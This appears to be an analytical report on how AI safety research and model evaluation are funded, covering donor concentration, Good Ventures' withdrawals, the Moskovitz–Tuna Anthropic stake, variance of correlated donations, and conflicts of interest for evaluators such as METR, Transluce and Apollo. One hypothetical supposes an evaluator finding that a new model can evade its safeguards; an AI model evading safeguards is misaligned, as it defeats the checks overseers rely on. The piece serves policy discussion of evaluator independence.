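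GiveWell's many other donors did not make up the difference when markets fell, as a lot of them were getting poorer at the same time. In *Organizational Updates* (2022), GiveWell cut its fundraising forecast for the year from $700–800 million to $500–600 million, mainly because of falling technology shares and cryptocurrencies. About $150 million of the drop came from Open Philanthropy's revised plan. The remaining $50 million or so implies that GiveWell expected other donors to give about a fifth less than it had forecast. It also told its supporters about this expected decline, in less detail.

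In a footnote to the July 2022 announcement, Berger wrote that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's shortage of money. He thought Open Philanthropy's talk of a tentative $500 million had led some donors to hold off because GiveWell seemed to have plenty. If a donor reduces a large pledge, the charity can therefore lose both that money and the gifts others would have made.

### When Good Ventures withdrew from some areas

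In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work. It had expanded into so many fields that it felt "stretched too thin", and its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to understand. The decision did not follow a crash in its shares. It affected less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and no more than 10% of any one field. Good Ventures stressed that the decision was not made by Open Philanthropy's staff and was not a judgement on the value of the work.

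A funding cut that is small for Good Ventures could be large for a grantee. The post *Has your organisation lost funding* describes the effect on Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The author also suspected that the group had lost significant money for research on whether digital minds could have feelings.

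Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but Good Ventures would not fund the work. Berger wrote in Open Philanthropy's announcement that relying so heavily on one funder "represents a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, and apologised to the grantees. In October 2025 he reported that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds after all, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups. A reversal after 16 months may come too late for a research team, because its staff will have found other jobs.

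In the discussion under the announcement, Moskovitz said he was short of more than money. Each controversial field also took up his time and attention and caused him worry, and he would rather see someone who felt strongly about insect welfare lead its funding. He recalled that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after it failed he became fixated on finding other donors.

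Habryka complained in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy had refused to support his attempts to diversify the field, including Lightspeed Grants, a platform he hoped would attract new donors. Another commenter asked how Open Philanthropy's money could make funding more diverse. If Moskovitz pays for three independent grantmakers, a group that one rejects can try the other two, but all three will be short of money if his fortune shrinks. Habryka's point about new donors was stronger, because a platform that brought in people with other fortunes would have reduced both the risk of relying on one grantmaker's judgment and the risk of relying on one fortune.

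### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. According to a *New York Times* profile quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), the stake was expected to be worth billions at the listing. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety", and he has said publicly that he worries Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control.

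The couple moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025, so they can no longer take it back for themselves. But Pollard reports that they have not disclosed which nonprofit holds it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the nonprofit has sold any shares or what causes it will support.

The Anthropic stake also ties the field's biggest current funder to the same company as the expected new donors. In 2022 Open Philanthropy said that Meta shares made up less of the couple's wealth than some people assumed, and the same may be true of their Anthropic shares now. Even so, a crash in AI shares would leave Good Ventures less able to replace lost funding than it was in 2022, when it could make up for some of what FTX grantees had lost.

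### Are charities with fewer sources of income less stable?

Research on nonprofits in general gives only modest support to the usual advice to diversify. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that American nonprofits with a more even mix of donations, earnings and investment income had less volatile revenue. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) pooled 40 studies and found that diversified nonprofits were, on average, in slightly better financial health.

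Some evidence also favours relying on one type of funder. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) looked at 144 American nonprofits that had started since 1970 and grown to at least $50 million a year. Most had raised the bulk of their money from one type of source, such as government or companies. They had become very good at dealing with that type of funder, whereas a group that seeks five kinds of income has to learn how to raise each one. But Foster and Fine looked only at organisations that succeeded, so they can't show how many others failed because they lost their main source of money.

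These studies mostly compare types of income, not numbers of donors. A charity with one billionaire donor and a charity with 10,000 small donors can look equally concentrated, since both rely on donations. An AI safety group that went from one donor to ten would also look much the same, so the studies provide little evidence about how much the nine extra donors would help.

### How much more donors help

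If a donor gives an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of 60% of that average, giving in a typical year might be anywhere from $4 million to $16 million.

*H* measures how concentrated the money is. It is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares of the total. With a single donor, *H* is 1. Two equal donors have shares of 0.5 each, so *H* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With ten equal donors, *H* is 0.1.

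The last ingredient is *r*, the correlation between any two donors' giving. It is 0 if their ups and downs are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts. Each donor's own swings contribute *s*²*H*, and the tendency of donors to move together contributes *s*²*r*(1 − *H*). Adding the two gives:

variance of total giving = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*]

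The table shows the standard deviation of total giving when *s* is 60%. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *s* or *r* for AI safety donors.

| | *r* = 0.1 (nearly independent) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 (mostly the same shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal donors (*H* = 0.5) | 44.5% | 52.0% | 56.9% |
| Ten equal donors (*H* = 0.1) | 26.2% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| A very large number of small donors (*H* near 0) | 19.0% | 42.4% | 53.7% |

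Going from two donors to ten cuts the swings in funding by about two-fifths if the donors' fortunes are nearly independent, but makes little difference if they mostly hold the same shares. In the latter case, even thousands of extra donors can't bring the swings below 53.7%. Funding from ten donors whose fortunes are moderately correlated is no steadier than funding from two whose fortunes are almost unrelated.

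A value of 60% for *s* is high but not absurd. Open Philanthropy supported GiveWell's recommendations with $100 million in 2020, $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, and planned to give $100 million a year for the next three years. The standard deviation of those six figures is about 61% of their average. They reflect one recipient and one funder's changing priorities, so they are only a rough guide to how much a donor's giving might vary.

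AI safety funding appears to be getting less concentrated. Manifund's estimates of the main funders' giving imply that *H* will fall from about 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026. That would reduce the standard deviation from 46% to 38% if *r* is 0.1, but only from 57% to 56% if *r* is 0.8. *H* will also fall less than these figures suggest, because Moskovitz gives through several of the funders.

Giving by donors with AI shares is probably highly correlated, but not perfectly. Two Anthropic employees face the same share price, but one may give steadily while the other stops to buy a house. If four-fifths of the variation in each person's giving came from the share price and the rest from private decisions, the correlation, *r*, would be 0.8. Giving by an OpenAI shareholder and an Anthropic shareholder might be less correlated, since one company could prosper at the other's expense. Both shareholders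 would still lose money if investors lost faith in AI.

The formula treats a donor's disappearance like any other swing, but extra donors do help a lot with that risk. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of disappearing in a given year because of fraud, a quarrel or a change of heart. A group with one donor has a 5% chance of losing everything. With ten equal donors who act independently, the chance of losing half the money or more is below one in ten thousand. Extra donors give this protection even if all ten hold Anthropic shares, though they would do little against a repeat of the 2022 fall in technology shares.

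The formula also shows how one committed funder can be steadier than many donors. The standard deviation of the total is proportional to *s*. A single donor who keeps reserves and commits money several years ahead might have an *s* of 30%, so an organization that relied on that donor alone would face swings of 30%. With ten donors, an *s* of 60% and an *r* of 0.8, it would face swings of 54%.

Donors who want to make AI safety funding more stable could therefore do more by selling some of their AI shares than by recruiting friends who own the same ones. If all ten cut their *s* to 30%, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 54% to 27%, even if *r* stayed at 0.8. The total would then be almost as steady as it would be with ten nearly independent donors with an *s* of 60% each.

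## What reliance on these donors means for researchers and evaluators

When a donor sells AI shares and gives the cash, the recipient's income is steadier and its findings are easier to trust. That trust is especially important for evaluators, because they judge the companies whose shares may fund their salaries. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about how independent the field is.

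### Whose money evaluators accept

METR has become stricter about donations from AI lab employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it also refused money from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice its limits were much tighter. It now refuses any gift "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models). That wording covers a grant that an Anthropic engineer recommends from a donor-advised fund.

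METR can follow this rule because it has many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and builds tools for examining them, accepts donations from AI developers' employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out money that would give a funder control over what it publishes, and commits it to reporting each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves. Transluce might have to criticise both companies, but the annual disclosure at least lets readers of its reports take this funding into account.

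Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants AI companies to pay for evaluations as they would for other professional services. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a market fee, and never one that depends on the result. Apollo refuses other grants and investments from companies it tests or expects to test, and staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluations of it.

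Epoch AI also takes paid work from AI companies, and seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's policy, stated in *We are committed to transparency*, is to charge companies for consulting so that its donors don't subsidise them. But in March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI company employees at FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses such gifts.

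Even METR's rule doesn't cover investors, so METR turns away money from an engineer with 1,000 Anthropic shares but can accept it from people who put far larger sums into the company. METR receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and now partly from Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor.

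*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes similar ties throughout the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. For example, one METR board member used to advise Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's standard for independent evaluations for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't cover pending job offers, which may tempt a tester more than any donation to their employer. Shared donors and colleagues don't prove that anyone has softened a report, but they make it hard to find a second opinion from someone with different ties.

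### What Anthropic requires of its reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets conditions for the outside experts who review its risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are. Under the July version, the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The policy warns against using teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

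An evaluator that owns donated Anthropic shares clearly has a financial interest in the company. An evaluator that received cash from Anthropic's staff last year is a harder case, because it owns nothing whose value depends on the company. Transluce would probably meet the policy's minimum conditions, since it doesn't depend entirely on AI companies. But the policy also requires more broadly that reviewers have no conflicts of interest, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve each choice of reviewer.

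Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wanted reviewers who had not just no shares but "a broad lack of any connections" that could cause a conflict of interest or look like one. He said that employees' donations could make such reviewers hard to find. The donations could therefore disqualify the groups that know the subject best. If only five nonprofits could review a risk report competently and four took money from Anthropic's staff, only one would be eligible.

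So far the policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Karnofsky said the company hoped to start regular reviews much earlier than the policy requires.

Anthropic has also hired a firm from outside the AI safety field. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture doesn't need gifts from Anthropic's staff, but it also helps its own clients adopt Anthropic's models, so after a damning report it could lose both Anthropic's fees and some of that client work.

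### How donated shares create an interest

Suppose an engineer gives an evaluator 100,000 Anthropic shares, worth $12.1 million at the price on 3 December 2026. The evaluator keeps the shares and later finds that Anthropic's new model can evade its safeguards. If publishing the result lowered the share price by 5%, the evaluator would lose about $605,000. The staff may publish anyway, but they have a reason to wait a week, run the test again or choose a milder word.

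An evaluator that receives shares in a listed company it tests might not be able to sell them once it has confidential results, because those results might move the share price and trading on them could be illegal. It could then have to keep the shares while it writes its report. It should therefore sell donated shares on arrival, before it has any confidential results, or ask the donor to sell them first. Gifts through donor-advised funds usually avoid the problem because they arrive as cash.

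An evaluator that receives cash rather than shares still has a financial interest in its donors' company if it hopes for more donations. If Anthropic's employees supplied 32% of a $20 million annual budget, they would give $6.4 million a year. If those gifts rose and fell in proportion to the share price, a 10% fall would cost the evaluator $640,000 a year, even though it owned no shares. A single report will seldom move the share price of such a large company by 10%, so the evaluator has more reason to worry that donors who dislike the report will give their money to someone else.

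Epoch AI invests some of its funds in chip and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains on these investments would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This hedge is sensible for a group that forecasts AI progress, but less suitable for one that tests models, and Epoch also does some testing.

### How sponsors have affected results in other fields

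Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding changes findings. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, compared drug and device studies that manufacturers had sponsored with studies they had not. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

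The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of research quality, so much of the difference in results may come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Evaluators make similar choices. For example, a model may fail a hacking test if it gets ten attempts but pass if it gets a thousand. Either result could be reported honestly, but they would give readers very different impressions of the model's hacking ability.

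The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers may sponsor studies of products that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. They also often design the studies, while a donor to an evaluator normally has no say in its tests. The 27% is evidence that money can affect careful research, but it doesn't measure how much an employee's gift would affect an AI evaluation.

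An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to what evaluators do. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned these factories' auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

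The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they would be harder to arrange in AI because a second team would need the same access to the model.

Funding can also damage trust in results that nobody has shown to be wrong. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed to measure models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems and this "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch also admits that it made a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding. It has promised to own its future benchmarks and offer every company access on equal terms.

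### The case for accepting employees' gifts

An employee's gift differs from a payment by the company. An engineer who gives $50,000 can't cut off an evaluator's access to models, and she may hope the evaluator finds problems her managers have missed. An evaluator with hundreds of such donors could withstand losing a few of them over a harsh report.

Anthropic's employee match weakens this argument, because up to three-quarters of an early employee's matched gift can come from the company. The employee still chooses the recipient, which limits the company's influence. But an evaluator that refuses direct funding from the company still receives its money if it accepts matched gifts.

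The stronger argument for taking the money is that nobody else may pay for the work. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, because METR had to compete for researchers with AI companies whose pay was soaring. If an evaluator with a $20 million budget relied on gifts from AI company staff as much as Transluce did in 2025, turning them down would cost it $7.6 million a year. It would have to drop some tests, and running those tests with a disclosed conflict of interest is usually more useful than not running them.

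Donors could avoid much of the conflict of interest by funding different kinds of work. Anthropic's employees could pay for work that doesn't involve judging their employer, such as training courses and basic research, which would free other donors' money for evaluators. If employees took over $5 million of a training programme's costs, its previous funder could give that $5 million to an evaluator. This works best if the previous funder has no stake in AI companies, but the field's two largest long-standing donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic.

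Refusing gifts doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR uses a large amount of free model access from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* describes its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, which looked at the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and needed the cooperation of all four companies. A company that dislikes an evaluator can refuse to cooperate next time. A law giving evaluators a right of access could prevent that, but a donation policy can't.

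### Planning around a gift that may not come

Suppose an evaluator costs $20 million a year to run. It has signed grants worth $12 million a year, and a donor has announced a gift of another $10 million a year. The managers think the gift is 60% likely to arrive. Their expected income, in millions of dollars, is:

12 + 0.6 × 10 = 18

The evaluator will receive either $22 million or $12 million, so it could fall well short of the $20 million it needs, even though $18 million looks close to that amount. The table assumes that the evaluator spends the full $20 million and that the signed grants pay out evenly over the year.

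| What happens to the gift | Income for the year | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives at the start of the year | $22 million | None |
| It arrives six months late | $22 million | $4 million by the middle of the year |
| It never arrives | $12 million | $8 million by the end of the year |

The evaluator therefore needs $8 million in reserve to hire to its full budget. That figure doesn't depend on the 60% chance, which is a guess. If the true chance were 30%, the evaluator would need its reserve more often, but the gap in a bad year would still be $8 million.

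The evaluator could manage with less if it were willing to cut costs quickly. Suppose the managers learn after six months that the gift isn't coming, and need another three months to reduce spending to $12 million a year. They will have overspent by $6 million over nine months. If they make no cuts and the gift fails for two years running, they will need $16 million.

A reserve can cover a bad year, but it would eventually run out. With a 60% chance of a $2 million surplus and a 40% chance of an $8 million shortfall, the evaluator loses an average of $2 million a year. For the budget to balance on average, the gift would have to be 80% likely. The evaluator also can't rely on its surpluses to build the reserve, because saving $8 million would take four good years, and the chance of four in a row would be only 13% if the donor decided afresh each year.

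The safest plan is for the evaluator to hire only the staff it can pay from its $12 million in signed grants, but it would then give up two-fifths of its planned work, and there is a 60% chance that it could have afforded most of that work. A better plan is to use the signed grants for work that can't be interrupted and fund the rest with the uncertain money.

### Research that can pause and testing that can't

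If funding arrives six months late, researchers can usually postpone a study of how models represent false statements. The data and code will still be there, although the researchers may have taken other jobs. But testing a model before its release can't wait, because millions of people may be using the model by the time the money arrives. Repeated tests also lose much of their value if some are missed. An evaluator that measures the same dangerous ability in every new model can't easily test a missed model later if the company has withdrawn it.

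The evaluator in the example might spend $11 million on testing and $9 million on research. Its signed grants would then cover all the testing, with $1 million left over. If the gift failed, it could pause most of the research and still test every new model. If testing cost $15 million instead, the evaluator would need at least $3 million in reserve to keep testing for a year.

Computing time is the easiest thing to buy with uncertain money, because an evaluator can plan a larger experiment and cancel it if the gift doesn't arrive. Hiring staff on those terms is much harder. Good researchers who could work at an AI company are unlikely to accept a contract that depends on a donor selling shares, and those who do may want higher pay for the risk.

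An individual researcher has even less room for error. Someone who gives up a $150,000 salary for a one-year grant might need half a year's pay in savings to cover a late payment and a job search. Before resigning, they should have a signed agreement with a payment date, not just an email from an employee who intends to give after the lockup.

### Longer grants and bigger reserves

The simplest remedy is for funders to sign longer grants. Coefficient Giving's recent multi-year awards to Epoch AI and Redwood Research let both groups offer longer-term jobs. But the donor gives up some freedom to move the money to something better, and the recipient may face a large funding gap when the grant ends. Long grants can also deepen dependence on one funder. Coefficient supplied about 96% of the money from donations for which Epoch AI publishes an amount. That total excludes consulting fees and small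 gifts. Renewing a two-year grant every year would reduce the gap, but the recipient would still depend on the same funder.

Reserves cost little compared with what donors have promised. The $8 million in the example is about 0.007% of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the listing price. Most donors would still prefer to pay for a new project, because money in a reserve achieves nothing visible until something goes wrong. An evaluator could ask each funder to add 10% for reserves, but on $12 million in signed grants that would raise only $1.2 million a year, and reaching $8 million would take almost seven years. It makes more sense for one large donor to provide the reserve at the start.

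An endowment would protect an evaluator if its donors paid late or changed their minds. An evaluator that spends $20 million a year would need $400 million to fund itself indefinitely at a 5% payout, or about $154 million to fund itself for ten years with returns of 5% a year. A large funder could afford the smaller sum, since Coefficient awarded slightly more, $160 million, to Resolution in 2026.

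The main drawback of an endowment is that an evaluator keeps its funding even if its work gets worse. Donors can't withdraw their money if its tests become outdated, and nobody else can easily make it improve. An endowment also leaves money unspent during years that many AI donors consider unusually important. A ten-year fund reduces this delay because it spends more of the money early than a permanent fund does.

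### Selling AI shares early

Selling AI shares as soon as the lockup allows would make donors' gifts steadier, but the donors would miss any later gain. A charity that sold $10 million of Anthropic shares at the offer price would have missed a gain of about $4.6 million by 3 December. If it had kept the shares and needed cash in late November, when the price was lowest, it would have received about $8.9 million. An evaluator with a payroll to meet should prefer the early sale, since a gain would pay for extra work but a badly timed fall could force it to lay off staff.

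Donors may stay loyal to a company after selling their shares in it. An engineer who has sold all of hers may still admire her colleagues and dislike a report that embarrasses them. But the report no longer costs her money, and the evaluator can truthfully tell readers that its income doesn't depend on the company's share price.

Until the lockup ends, donors who already have cash could lend against the expected gifts or guarantee them. An $8 million guarantee would protect the evaluator in the example as well as a reserve would, and the guarantor would pay nothing if the gift arrived.

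### Pooled funds with independent trustees

In a pooled fund, many donors contribute money and trustees decide who gets it. The evaluator doesn't need to please any single donor, and a donor angered by a report can't withdraw money already in the pool. The Gujarat experiment supports this approach, particularly if the trustees also assign evaluators to companies.

The UK AI Security Institute's research fund is a partial example, because AI companies contribute to it but a government body runs it. The companies' own AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down, a warning that a voluntary pool may last only as long as its backers stay interested. Astralis avoids the conflict by refusing the industry's money, but gives up the largest new source of funding.

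Anthropic could pay for a more durable version. One per cent of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund was worth about $700 million at the offer price. If Anthropic gave those shares irrevocably to a separate charity that sold them and paid out 5% a year, evaluators would receive about $35 million annually. That is 1.75 times the budget of the evaluator in the example. The charity's trustees would need fixed terms, no AI shares and no realistic prospect of a job at Anthropic.

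Such trustees would be hard to find. People who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one have often worked at an AI company or have friends at one. Trustees from other fields, such as retired judges or aviation safety inspectors, would be more independent but would need technical advisers, who might have the same ties. A pool would also add another committee between the donor and the work, so grants would probably take longer.

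### Government money

Government funding doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, and governments have their own reasons to want accurate tests. METR already receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has also done technical consulting for that office this year.

Public funding for this work is small so far. METR describes its European contract as a small part of its income, and an award of the size that DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams would cover less than a month of a $20 million annual budget. A government could afford the whole budget, but an election or a spending review can end a programme as suddenly as a donor can. Officials may also want a say in which results the public sees, especially if a test reveals a new way to attack computer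 systems.

Governments could instead do the testing themselves, but Berger has said they struggle to keep staff, and Karnofsky doubts that their agencies would be willing to comment publicly on particular companies' risk practices. Funding independent nonprofits would avoid both problems, as long as the contract lets them publicly criticize both the company and the government.

### Fees and levies on AI companies

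AI companies can easily afford to pay for their own evaluations. Apollo Research and FAR.AI already charge for their work, and Accenture will too. Fees grow with demand, and they spare donors from paying for something that benefits a very rich company. But a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a more lenient one next time. Apollo's rule against payments that depend on the result is useful, but it doesn't prevent this.

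Under a compulsory levy, the money would still come from the companies, but they would have no choice about providing it. A levy of 0.2% on OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough for five evaluators the size of the one in the earlier example. Revenue usually changes more slowly than a share price, so the evaluators' income would also be steadier than if it came from gifts of shares.

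Other industries already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and Bak-Coleman sees its resident inspectors as the model for placing evaluators inside AI companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, most of it from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. The companies still hire their own auditors, though, so the fee pays only for checking the auditors' work.

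A levy requires a law, and the companies would lobby over the rate and who had to pay it. Whoever distributed the money would also have great power over evaluators. A levy can disappear too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting board, although that part didn't become law. So an evaluator that relied entirely on a levy would still need a reserve.
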